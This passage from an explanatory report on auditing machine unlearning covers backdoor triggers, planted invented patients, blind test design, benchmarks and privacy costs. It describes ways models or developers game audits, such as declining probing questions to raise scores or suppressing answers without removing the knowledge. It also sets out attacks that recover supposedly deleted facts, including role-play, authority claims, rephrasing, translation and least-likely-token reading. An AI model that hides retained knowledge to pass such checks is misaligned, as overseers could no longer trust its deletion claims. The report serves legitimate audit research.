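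Before asking for deletion, the user queries the model with fresh samples that carry the trigger. The share that gets the target label estimates p, the success rate while the data are still in the model. The user then does the same with a trigger nobody has planted to estimate q, the success rate for a model that never saw the trigger. If p and q are close, the model did not learn the trigger and the test cannot work. Otherwise, the user requests deletion, waits, and sends n new triggered samples through an anonymous channel so that the company cannot tell who is asking.

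The user then chooses between two hypotheses. Under H₀ the company deleted the data, and under H₁ it did not. The user rejects H₀ if more than t of the n samples get the target label. The false-fail rate is α, and the false-pass rate is β. The user sets a limit for α and takes the smallest t that satisfies the first line below. The second line then gives β:

Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k) ≤ α, summed over k from t + 1 to n

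β = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to t

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. (The theorem as printed makes t one step lower, but the paper's reported error rates match this version.)

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, p was 95.67% and q was 7.75%. With 30 queries and α limited to 0.001, t is 8, so the user accuses the company if nine or more samples get the target label. This test would wrongly accuse a company that had deleted the data about 0.03% of the time, and the probability β of missing a company that had kept the data is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

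Sommer and colleagues ran the test on four image and two text datasets. In the main experiment, 5% of users took part, and each put the trigger on half of their samples. With 30 queries and α at 10⁻³, the false-pass rate β was never above 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the same number of queries and the same α, a membership inference attack, which does not mark the data, missed between 71% and 99.8% of the failed deletions.

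Those figures use the average p and q across users, and the test is less reliable for individual users. Some users' triggers still worked after their data had been deleted, probably because another user had picked a similar pattern and the same label. The false-pass rate for a user acting alone ranged from 0.04% to 8.1% depending on the dataset, and fell to 0.04% or less when three users pooled their results. The test also weakens if the company finds the marked samples. On CIFAR-10 it still worked after half of them had been removed from the training data, but with 70% removed it missed about 80% of failed deletions.

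Sommer and colleagues suggest that the FTC could recruit users to run such tests on a facial recognition company like Clearview AI. The users would have to plant their triggers before the company trained its model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *EVE*, consider this impractical because people cannot predict which data they will later want deleted. This objection is serious for private individuals but less so for a regulator, who can plan the deletion from the start. However, a regulator still cannot use planted items to check a model already trained without them.

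A more basic objection is that the trigger's failure does not show the company deleted the user's unmarked records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, point out that the link between a trigger and a false label is separate from anything the model learned from the unmarked records. If the company retrains without the user's data, both disappear. But with approximate unlearning, they report, accuracy on the triggered records falls much faster than accuracy on the unmarked ones, so the trigger can stop working while the unmarked records still influence the model. Athena's main results do not address this, because the researchers had left the "deleted" users' data out of training altogether.

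Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose adding a hidden mark to genuine samples without changing their labels. Their scheme requires a special training procedure, so it suits a company that cooperates in building the model. Without that cooperation, an auditor can plant an ordinary record, like Morrow's, and ask the model about its content instead of using a trigger. This tests the kind of deletion that real people request, although only for invented people.

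### Choosing the deletions by lot

Suppose an auditor invents 400 patients, including Morrow. The auditor gives each patient a clinic, a doctor, a medicine and an insurer, picking each at random from a list of ten. A model that has no information about a patient will get 10% of questions about these details right on average.

Before training, the auditor randomly sets aside 100 patients, whose records will never go into the training data. The other 300 records go in. After training, the auditor asks the model all four questions about each of the 300 patients and keeps those for whom it gets at least three right. Without this check, every record that the model had failed to learn would later count as a successful deletion. A model that had learned nothing and was guessing would pass for a given patient only 0.37% of the time, so about one of the 300 should pass by luck. Suppose 280 pass.

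The auditor draws lots again only at this point, then requests deletion for 140 of the 280. The other 140 stay in the model as one control group, and the 100 never-trained patients are a second. When the developer reports that the deletion is complete, the auditor asks the same questions about all three groups. The table shows made-up percentages of correct answers for some possible outcomes.

| Group | Before deletion | Removed or well hidden | Partly removed | Neighbours damaged | Answer avoided |
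|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requested (140) | 95 | 10 | 27 | 10 | 1 |
| Kept (140) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 30 | 95 |
| Never trained (100) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the "partly removed" column, the requested group scores 17 points above the never-trained group, compared with 85 points for the kept group. About 20% (17/85) of the original advantage is left, so the removal claim is false. In the next column, the deletion seems to have worked, but it also destroyed most of what the model had learned about patients outside the deletion request, which an auditor would have missed without the kept group.

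The last column shows a failed deletion, although it looks like the most thorough one. A model that had lost the records would still be right 10% of the time by chance. A score of 1% means that the model avoids the correct answers, as in Deeb and Roger's "1948" example, so the records still influence its weights.

Choosing the patients by lot ensures that the requested and kept groups differ only by chance and by the request itself. If the auditor chose the patients by hand, or let the developer choose, the requested group might contain the records that the model had learned least well. With more patients, the auditor can detect smaller differences, but even the best outcome in the table doesn't let the auditor tell whether records were removed or hidden.

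Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the same idea to test the ε in the formal definition of unlearning. They split candidate data into batches and randomly choose half of them to train on and then unlearn, leaving the rest out of training. The auditor, who must not know which batches were chosen, examines the unlearned model and guesses whether each batch was used, skipping doubtful ones if they wish. If unlearning worked perfectly, about half of the guesses would be right. A higher score, averaged over repeated runs, gives a lower bound on ε.

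The lower bounds on ε were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often above 50 or 60 for methods without one, such as gradient ascent on the forget set. At ε = 50, the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which amounts to no guarantee. This audit is hard to run on a large language model because the auditor has to train many models and apply unlearning to them. The test with 400 patients needs only one training run, since each patient serves as a small separate trial, but its result is less general.

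The never-trained group in the patient test shows how often a model guesses correctly, but not what a properly unlearned model's internal representation should look like. Sun and Wei (2026) prove in *SMI* that unlearned items occupy different positions from never-trained ones in a model's internal representation. Audits that count an item as forgotten once it no longer looks like training data are therefore too optimistic.

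### Do planted facts behave like real knowledge?

The main weakness of all these tests is that an invented fact may be easier or harder to remove than a real one, depending largely on when the model learns it. Most large models learn from a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining, before any fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and two similar benchmarks test unlearning only on knowledge from fine-tuning, while real requests may concern knowledge from pretraining.

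Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that a developer can remove everything a model learned in fine-tuning, without harming the rest of its knowledge, by going back to the version saved just before. There is no such version to return to for pretrained knowledge. Under the assumptions of their proof, removing enough pretrained knowledge always damages something else, and the minimum damage grows with the amount removed. In their experiments on models that handle both images and text, fine-tuned knowledge also disappeared much faster than pretrained knowledge. However, the pretrained items were real faces and landmarks, while the fine-tuned ones were invented, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of when an item was learned from the effect of whether it was real.

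The obvious remedy is to plant invented text in the pretraining data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, a set of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models come in pairs, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages, including biographies made from templates, court cases, book extracts and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted text, so they knew the true number of copies. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

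Each model without planted text can act as a reference model for its partner. The random assignment also provides the groups for an unlearning test. Wei and colleagues took the passages with 256 copies, requested deletion of half and kept the other half, and used the passages with zero copies as the never-trained group. They tried three unlearning methods on their largest model, and none brought the deleted half down to the level of the reference model while leaving the rest intact. All three damaged the kept passages, as in the "neighbours damaged" column above.

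Hubble also shows how many copies of a text must be planted before a model learns it. The researchers measured how well standard membership tests ranked planted biographies above never-planted ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the best score was 0.57 for biographies that appeared once, about 0.90 for 16 copies, and 1 for 64. The same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. In the smaller models, text planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end, while text planted only in the last quarter was remembered better than text spread throughout.

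Maini and colleagues expect most deletion requests to come from people who appear in only a few documents, but a planted person who appears once may leave too faint a trace to test. The auditor can repeat the record to strengthen the trace. However, *Behemoth* (2026), which trains models entirely on synthetic facts, cites earlier work showing that frequent items are harder to unlearn and that removing them does more damage. Tests with heavily repeated records could therefore underestimate how well a developer handles ordinary requests, while tests with records planted in fine-tuning could overestimate it.

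An auditor can measure part of this effect by planting different patients at different numbers of copies, spread through pretraining, and randomizing within each level. If deletion works equally well for 16, 64 and 256 copies, it is more plausible that it also works for rarer records. The wording should vary too. At high repetition, Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model answered more questions from a person's name alone after training on paraphrases of the biography than after training on exact copies. Cui and colleagues found that varied wording made a planted fact slightly weaker, but the difference shrank as they added documents.

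### Harmless subjects in place of hazardous ones

An auditor checking whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model should not plant working instructions for a weapon. If the deletion failed, the test would have made the model more dangerous. The auditor can instead plant information about a harmless subject, invented or real, that the developer has to remove in the same way.

Harry Potter is a common choice among real subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store knowledge of a topic in a separate component, which the developer can switch off. With the Harry Potter component off, a model scored about the same on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions as one retrained without the topic. An auditor testing for knowledge of pathogens would have no such retrained model to compare against. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) studies how to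 build forget sets for Harry Potter, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its forget sets matched the target subject better than the alternatives for Harry Potter and biosecurity, but an existing forget set did better for cybersecurity. Good results on a harmless subject may therefore not carry over to every hazardous one.

Tests based on historical events better reflect how knowledge is connected. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses topics such as the Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart in 1986. The model should lose the facts of the disaster, however they are worded, but keep other facts about the same shuttle, the later Columbia disaster, and other accidents and space missions. This shows how far unlearning damages related knowledge, which a set of unrelated fake postcodes cannot show. But the auditor loses much of the certainty that invented facts provide,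 because facts about a famous event appear in countless documents and a model can infer some of them from others.

An auditor could also invent a subject whose facts are connected, such as a branch of chemistry with its own substances and rules, plant textbooks about it, and ask questions that can be answered only by combining several rules. Existing unlearning methods seem likely to struggle to remove such a subject. *Behemoth* cites work in which researchers taught models additional facts with deep relationships, and the unlearning methods either left implied facts in place or destroyed unrelated ones.

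Even then, the invented chemistry would be linked to real chemistry only where the auditor had connected them. Hu and colleagues note that knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack is closely tied to general knowledge of computer security, and that harmless pieces of information can combine into something harmful. A developer can remove knowledge of an invented substance without affecting anything its customers need, but removing a model's ability to attack networks may also remove some of its ability to defend them. A test on a harmless subject does not show whether the developer was willing to accept that loss.

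## Keeping the developer from knowing which items are tests

The results for the invented patients apply to real deletion requests only if the developer handles both the same way. A developer that recognised the tests could take special care over them, or it could leave the model unchanged and adjust only the answers to questions it expected from the auditor.

Something similar has happened in online advertising. Meta runs a public library of the ads on its platforms, which regulators search for scams. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for. The company repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found, which gave the regulators a false impression of how well it was policing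 its ads.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*Really Unlearned?*, 2024) and Zhou, Zhu and Liu (*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, 2026) found that a developer can pass output-based checks without real unlearning. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same for some checks based on training records.

Making a test blind prevents only special treatment of the test items. It doesn't help if the developer handles all requests equally badly, for instance by filtering answers about anyone who has asked for deletion. Ilka Morrow's name would then be on the filter's list along with the real ones. To detect this kind of filtering, the auditor has to examine the model's internal representations or train the model further.

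### Hiding records, requests and questions

Planted records should reach the developer by the same route as real ones. Sommer and colleagues want a regulator to recruit test users who would look like any others and upload their marked photos through several accounts. Medical records come through a clinic, so someone there has to know about the test and cooperate, like the police officers who let their names be used for Houston's blind samples.

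Repetition and isolation make a planted record useful, but they can also give it away. Repetition helps because the Hubble models needed many copies of a biography before they clearly memorized it. Sixteen copies of one record would look odd, so the auditor could instead plant sixteen different documents about one patient, such as referrals, invoices and appointment letters. An isolated record can stand out because most real people leave traces elsewhere. The auditor could give Morrow a few traces, such as a forum post about gardening, as long as they contain none of the details the auditor will test.

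If 140 deletion requests arrive in one week from new email addresses, the developer will notice, so the auditor should spread them over months. How well they blend in depends on how many real requests the developer receives. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google received 3.2 million right-to-be-forgotten requests between 2014 and 2019. That is well over a thousand a day, enough to hide almost any test, while a company that gets five a month would almost certainly notice a test request. Developers may also ask for proof of identity, which an invented patient does not have. A regulator could issue cover documents if it had the power to do so, or volunteers could lend their real names to invented records.

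After the deletion, the test described earlier requires the auditor to ask the model four questions about each of 380 patients, or 1,520 in all. The auditor can send them a few at a time from many accounts, over an anonymous network such as Tor. Spacing them out also helps because a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before it has to answer any, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, a 2025 paper on fairness audits, points out. Questions about the kept patients make those about the deleted ones somewhat harder to spot. Questions about the never-trained patients are riskier, because the developer could notice that someone keeps asking about people who are not in its data.

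Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol for auditors who cannot question the model anonymously, for example because the developer has not released it. The developer answers a large set of candidate questions and sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from all the answers, so that the developer cannot change them later. The auditor then looks up only the answers it needs, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching database entries without the database's owner learning which ones.

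The protocol makes cheating harder. Godinot and colleagues show that in an ordinary fairness audit with 400 questions, split equally between two groups of people, a provider can hide a disparity of one percentage point by changing two answers. A provider that does not know which 400 questions count has to falsify many more answers, and the auditor is more likely to catch it.

They developed this for models that give yes-or-no decisions, but the idea could also apply to deletion. The developer would answer the same four questions about everyone who had requested deletion. The auditor would look up only the answers about the invented patients, so it would not need to see any about real people.

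### Sealing the list

Secrecy also lets the auditor cheat. If nobody else knows which patients are tests, the auditor could drop the ones the developer deleted properly, or change the pass mark after seeing the results.

The auditor can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list before training begins. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, which has 64 characters in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The auditor's file contains the planted records, the never-trained patients, the questions and the scoring rules. It also includes a long random number, so that a developer that guesses the other contents can't confirm the guess by hashing it. After the audit, the auditor releases the file, and anyone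 can check that it matches the published hash.

The test with 400 patients needs a second hash, because the auditor chooses the 140 deletions only after finding out which records the model has learned. The auditor publishes this hash, which covers that choice, just before sending the first request.

A matching hash shows that the auditor did not change the list, but not that the list was fair. An auditor could also seal several lists and open only the one that produced the result it wanted. A public register with a single entry for each audit would expose that. Once the auditor opens a list, it can't use those patients again. It can limit this loss by hashing each patient's entry separately, with a different random number for each, and opening only the entries that the developer disputes.

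### Holding back parts of a hazardous subject

When the audit concerns hazardous knowledge, the auditor has no stream of individual requests in which to hide a test. The auditor has to describe the subject so that the developer knows what to remove. If the subject is an invented branch of chemistry, the developer can tell from the description that it is a test, because nobody else would want that subject removed. The audit then measures how well the developer can remove knowledge when it tries, which may be better than how well it usually does. If the subject is a real hazard, the request is genuine, and the auditor has to hide only the test questions.

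Suppose the subject has 20 subtopics. The description covers all of them, but the auditor gives the developer sample documents and questions for only 12, chosen at random, and keeps its material on the other eight secret. Before unlearning, the model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly on both sets, where guessing would give 25%. If it scores 27% on the 12 disclosed subtopics and 60% on the other eight after unlearning, the developer has removed what the samples covered but not the whole subject. A test on the disclosed subtopics alone would have wrongly passed the model.

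Xu and colleagues use a related method for classifiers. A user alters a few training samples so that the model mislabels a different sample, then asks the developer to delete the altered ones. If the developer complies, the model should label the other sample correctly again. The developer cannot tell from the deletion request which sample the user will check. Xu and colleagues construct the link between the altered samples and the checked sample mathematically, whereas an auditor of hazardous knowledge relies on the subtopics belonging to the same subject.

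The method is unfair to the developer if the description does not clearly cover the subtopics held back. Outside experts could compare the description with the list of subtopics before the auditor seals it. The auditor should also hold back questions about neighbouring subjects that the model is supposed to keep, or the developer could protect only the knowledge it expects to be tested. Zhou and colleagues likewise keep their control items and pass mark secret until the developer has submitted its model.

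### Tests that go missing or get recognised

Many planted records may never reach the model. Cui and colleagues found that varied wording helps such records get past duplicate filters, but a developer may also look for tampering. One defence that Sommer and colleagues tried against their own test usually found 40% to 60% of the marked samples. The auditor will detect such losses by questioning the model before requesting any deletions.

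The developer could also filter out the invented patients later. If it identifies them and removes them all from its next model, it will remove the 140 kept patients along with the 140 deleted ones. The model's scores on the kept patients would then fall to chance, while its scores on comparable real people would not. The kept group can therefore show that the developer has recognised the tests, but only if the developer removes that group too.

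Test items are easier to recognise when they look artificial. If one language model writes all the records, they can share words and sentence patterns, like the "echoes" and "whispers" in the first TOFU author profiles. Repeated testing makes this worse, because each list the auditor reveals gives the developer more examples of planted records. An auditor that runs tests every year should change how it writes the records as well as the names in them.

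How much does recognition matter? Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of catching a provider that falsifies some of its answers, and the same arithmetic works for deletion requests. Suppose that a developer neglects a share s of the requests it believes to be real, but handles every test it recognises perfectly. If the auditor sends k test requests, and each escapes recognition with probability q, the chance that the developer neglects at least one of them is

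P = 1 − (1 − q·s)^k

If a developer neglects 10% of requests and never recognises a test, 30 tests have a 96% chance of including at least one that it neglects. If it recognises some tests and honours all of those, the chance is still 95% at Houston's recognition rate of about 6%, but falls to 79% if it recognises half the tests and to 26% if it recognises nine in ten. Recognition also makes the developer look better than it is, since a developer that recognises half the tests will neglect only about 5% of them, half its true rate.

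The formula assumes that the developer recognises each test independently. In practice, one clue, such as a shared email provider, could expose the whole set at once, making the tests useless however many there are.

An auditor should therefore measure how often its tests can be recognised. Houston's analysts report their suspicions, but an auditor cannot rely on a developer to do the same. It could instead hire an outside team, bound by confidentiality, to pick out the planted records from a mixture of planted and real ones. Picking 60 of 100 planted records and 10 of 100 real ones would show that the planted records are too easy to recognise, while picking 10 of each would be no better than guessing. The auditor could check its requests and questions in the same way. The developer may still recognise more tests than the outside team does, because it can also search its full dataset and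 server logs.

### What the auditor learns about other people

*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers the case in which the developer also distrusts the auditor. In this setting, the developer may carry out only part of the unlearning, and the auditor follows the rules but tries to find out whose data are still in the model. The paper proves that an auditor who can only query the model cannot reliably catch partial unlearning without also learning something about the retained data.

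The proof covers convex models, such as logistic regression, for which training has a single best solution. Deleting the forget set shifts the model's weights in a certain direction. Any one retained record has also shifted them, and its direction usually overlaps a little with the first. A query that is sensitive to the deletion is then also somewhat sensitive to whether that record was in the training data. If a is the audit's false-pass rate and b its false-fail rate, the auditor's advantage L in guessing whether the record was there satisfies, apart from error terms that shrink as the dataset grows,

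L ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − a − b)

The number κ is larger when the two directions overlap more and when the forget set is small. An audit with no errors has a + b = 0, so L is at least κ or 1, whichever is smaller. An auditor could avoid the leak by choosing queries that are insensitive to the retained records, but it would have to know those records first.

The leak is very uneven across records. In the logistic regression experiments, κ was close to zero for most retained records but high for a few. When the forget set was at most a tenth of the data, Tang and colleagues found an advantage of at least 0.2 · (1 − a − b) for the most exposed record. With both error rates at 5%, that minimum is 0.18, which would raise an auditor's accuracy from 50% to 59%.

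Large neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not apply to them. Tang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 128 small networks trained on shopping records and 32 trained on photographs. More queries again reduced the auditor's errors and increased what it could infer about retained data. Ten random queries were enough to expose a developer that had done only a tenth of the unlearning. The study did not include language models.

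Planting invented patients may not avoid the problem. In the photograph experiments, the leak was worse when the forget set came from a single category, because retained pictures in that category resembled the deleted ones. Invented patients who closely resemble real ones are harder for the developer to spot, but the real patients they resemble may be more exposed to the auditor. Questioning the model before and after the deletion, as the patient test requires, could add to the exposure. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that access to both the original and the unlearned model creates privacy risks of its own.

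None of the obvious remedies is enough by itself. If the developer adds noise to the model's answers, the auditor can compensate with more queries. Cryptographic proofs that the developer ran the unlearning procedure reveal less, but a dishonest developer may be able to forge them. Tang and colleagues suggest combining several protections and regard a private, reliable and forgery-resistant audit as an open problem. A small leak may be acceptable when the auditor is a data protection authority, which can already demand to see personal data in an investigation, but it is a stronger objection to audits by private firms.

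The developer could keep outsiders away from the model by producing the evidence itself. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that the developer measure how much unlearning reduced the model's probability of giving each answer, then show that the drop is larger for deleted records than for retained ones. The paper compared eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, and none combined such evidence with thorough forgetting, intact performance and resistance to leaks. Several produced clear evidence of deletion but also made the deleted data easy for outsiders to identify.

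Tiwary and colleagues then improved the scores by training models to widen the measured drop and by screening answers drafted by the original model. Screening hides the information without removing it, because the original model is still in use. The developer producing this evidence also knows exactly which records count, so the evidence cannot replace a blind test.

### Covert planting and consent

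A developer could reasonably object to an auditor putting false records into its product and lying to its staff. A user who asks a medical chatbot about epilepsy clinics in Graz, for example, might get the name of Morrow's invented doctor.

Sommer and colleagues answer a version of this objection for their triggers. Only the person who planted a trigger knows it, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes even if every user plants one, and malicious users could plant triggers anyway. This answer is less convincing for invented facts in a language model, because anyone might come across them by asking an ordinary question. The auditor can reduce the risk by inventing only details that nobody would act on. It can also reveal the list after the audit, so that the developer can leave the remaining records out of its next training run.

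The deception is easier to justify if the developer knows about the programme. A regulator could announce how many tests it will send each year without saying which records, requests or questions they are. Houston's analysts work under the same arrangement. The developer could agree to the tests as a condition of a licence or contract, which would also protect the auditor from claims that it had broken the developer's terms of use. The announcement may make the developer more careful, but if the developer can't identify the tests, it has to be more careful with every request.

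Lin and colleagues modelled a related choice, whether a regulator should announce the number of inspections in advance or keep it secret. The developer decides how thoroughly to unlearn by weighing the loss of accuracy against the risk of a fine. Announcing the number always gave the regulator a better overall result, counting fines, inspection costs and the value it placed on compliance. But a regulator that cared mostly about fines and costs would announce fewer inspections than it would carry out if it kept the number secret, and the developer would unlearn less thoroughly. The model therefore supports announcing the programme only if the regulator commits to enough tests, and it does not cover hidden test items.

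An announcement also gives a dishonest developer a reason to start looking for planted records. Fully covert tests avoid this and may be justified when a regulator already suspects a company and has the legal power to investigate it in secret. For routine audits, an announced programme with hidden items is better because it keeps most of the benefit of blinding and the developer has agreed to it.

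## Questioning the model and inspecting its internals

When a developer reports that it has deleted Ilka Morrow's record, the simplest check is to ask the model about her. Researchers score the answers with standard benchmarks, but they can find what the benchmarks miss by questioning the model more persistently and inspecting its internals.

### What the benchmark scores measure

TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares an unlearned model with a reference model. It starts from a truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues calculate for each question about a deleted author:

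R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers ÷ P(correct answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and length is the number of tokens in it. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The correct answer is a paraphrase, because training inflates the probability of the original wording. The wrong answers have the same form but different facts.

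Suppose a model gives a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 to a paraphrase of "Ilka Morrow has epilepsy" and an average of 0.15 to versions naming five other illnesses. The truth ratio R is then 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. If R rises to about 1 after unlearning, the model no longer gives the true diagnosis a higher probability than the average false one. Even a model that was never trained on the record may not score exactly 1, because some answers are easier to guess than others. The benchmark therefore compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the whole forget set with the reference model's. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the two sets of ratios could have come from the same distribution. A value near 0 means the two models clearly differ, and a value near 1 means the test found no difference.

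Finding no difference is weak evidence when the smallest forget set has only 40 questions. The score also requires a reference model, which an auditor of a large commercial model will rarely have. A developer can also raise the score without removing any knowledge. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, raised one model's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 without changing its weights, by making it decline questions that seemed likely to expose leftover knowledge.

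MUSE, the Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, uses Harry Potter books and BBC News articles. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes three of its measures: whether the model can reproduce the deleted text, whether it can answer questions about that text, and whether it can still answer questions about the retained text. All three use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L works well for detecting copied passages but badly for checking facts. "Morrow's clinic is in Linz" would score high against "Morrow's clinic is in Graz" because only one word differs, while a correct answer in different words can score low.

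The usual benchmark for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, by the count in *ICCU* (2026). Experts wrote questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it, and left out anything they thought too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the excluded biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive material.

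In its creators' tests, the unlearning method CUT reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the developer would have wanted to keep.

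A low score on multiple-choice questions can mislead, even though the correct answers are known. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.0% in biology after unlearning, far below chance, because it hardly ever chose an option. When it did, it was right 59.4% of the time. Translating the questions into Hindi raised its score to 37.4%. Relative increases can mislead too. The largest in the paper, 1,750%, was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% in cybersecurity, which is still below chance.

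The WMDP questions are also poorly matched to the documents supplied as their forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched those documents for long keywords from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything it had learned from the documents and still answer many questions using knowledge from other sources. A low score after unlearning would then have to come from removing broader knowledge or from suppressing the answers.

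### Asking again with adaptive questions

All of these scores come from plain questions, but someone who wants the information can keep rephrasing. Gupta and colleagues tested how much difference rephrasing makes. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods add instructions or examples to the input and don't change the weights. The forget quality of these two fell below 0.01 when the forget set grew to 20 authors, so the researchers attacked only the four methods that change the weights.

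The attacks covered the smallest forget set, 40 questions about two authors. One language model wrote the attack questions and revised those that failed. The attacks included requests to play a role, claims of special authority, reworded questions and texts to complete. Another language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The judge scored 1,280 answers, one for each combination of eight kinds of attack, 40 questions and four methods.

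| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model to make the deleted answers less likely, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the deleted material. The attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against the paper's "unprotected base model". *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a summary Microsoft Research published on 30 November 2026, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

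Some of the recovered answers are hard to explain unless the models had retained the facts, which refutes the claim that unlearning had removed them. The AltPO model reproduced word for word the original answer that one author had won the Prix Goncourt. The NPO model reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. The paper's main example is less convincing. The SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, which could be guessed from his surname.

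The percentages are less certain than these individual cases because the judge makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the three disagreements, the correct answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, but the judge gave this a leakage score of 0.739. The high score may reflect the form of the sentence, since the wrong answer repeats 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the same order. In the other two disagreements, the judge counted a wrong answer as a leak and missed a true leak, which it scored 0.190.

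Gupta and colleagues support the judge by showing that its scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L (0.924). But ROUGE-L also gives credit to a wrong answer in the right form, so the correlation is weak evidence that the judge can recognise facts. The ten cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate either, because the researchers picked them to cover a range of methods and attacks.

A better check would run the same attacks on a model that had never learned about the authors and give its answers to the same judge. Gupta and colleagues report no such result. A model without the facts will often invent a fluent answer, and the judge might count some of those answers as leaks. The retries make this more likely because each one is another chance to cross the threshold.

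The missing score for a never-taught model could change the conclusion a great deal. Assume that the fine-tuned model scored 87.5% before unlearning. If a never-taught model scored 10%, NPO would have left (72.8 − 10)/(87.5 − 10), or about 81%, of the difference between the two. If a never-taught model scored 70%, NPO would have left only 16%. But the paper attributes the 87.5% to an "unprotected base model", which it does not define. The term probably means the fine-tuned model, but elsewhere the paper uses "base language model" for Llama before it was fine-tuned on the authors. If the 87.5% came from that model, it would be the judge's false-alarm rate.

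The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 answers (2.95%). However, they asked each question plainly, without adapting it, and counted a leak when the ROUGE-L score was above 0.3 instead of using the judge. They describe checking the translated questions but not translating the answers back. An answer in Japanese would share few words with an English reference, whether or not it was correct. They counted no leaks in Japanese, Arabic or Hindi, but 10% in German. In Doshi and Stickland's multiple-choice tests, where wording does not affect the score, translation was one of the most effective ways to recover answers. The 2.95% is therefore poor evidence that translation is harmless.

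### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

An auditor who can see the probability of every possible next token can look for a fact without getting the model to state it. Hu and colleagues did this with their Fake Private Information set. They gave each unlearned model a question together with the start of the answer, such as "Angelina Miller's postcode is". Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so the researchers considered only letters for the first character, only digits for the second, and so on. At each step they chose the least likely character.

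This works because of the way many unlearning methods suppress an answer. Suppose the next character is a digit, and the correct one is 7. A model that knows nothing about the person might give each digit a probability of about 10%. Training on the record raises the probability of 7 to nearly 100%. Gradient ascent then lowers it, but nothing makes the method stop at 10%. It may push 7 down to 0.001%, leaving about 11% for each of the other digits. The model will now almost never print 7, but 7 stands out as the least likely digit, like "1948" in Deeb and Roger's example.

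The most striking result came from a model trained to forget with gradient ascent and a penalty for changing its behaviour on the retain set. When the researchers asked it for the deleted postcodes in the usual way, it produced nonsense and appeared to have forgotten everything. But selecting the characters it rated least likely recovered nearly 97% of the postcode characters. The test covered only 120 characters, from four questions about each of five people, and blind guessing would get about 7% of them right.

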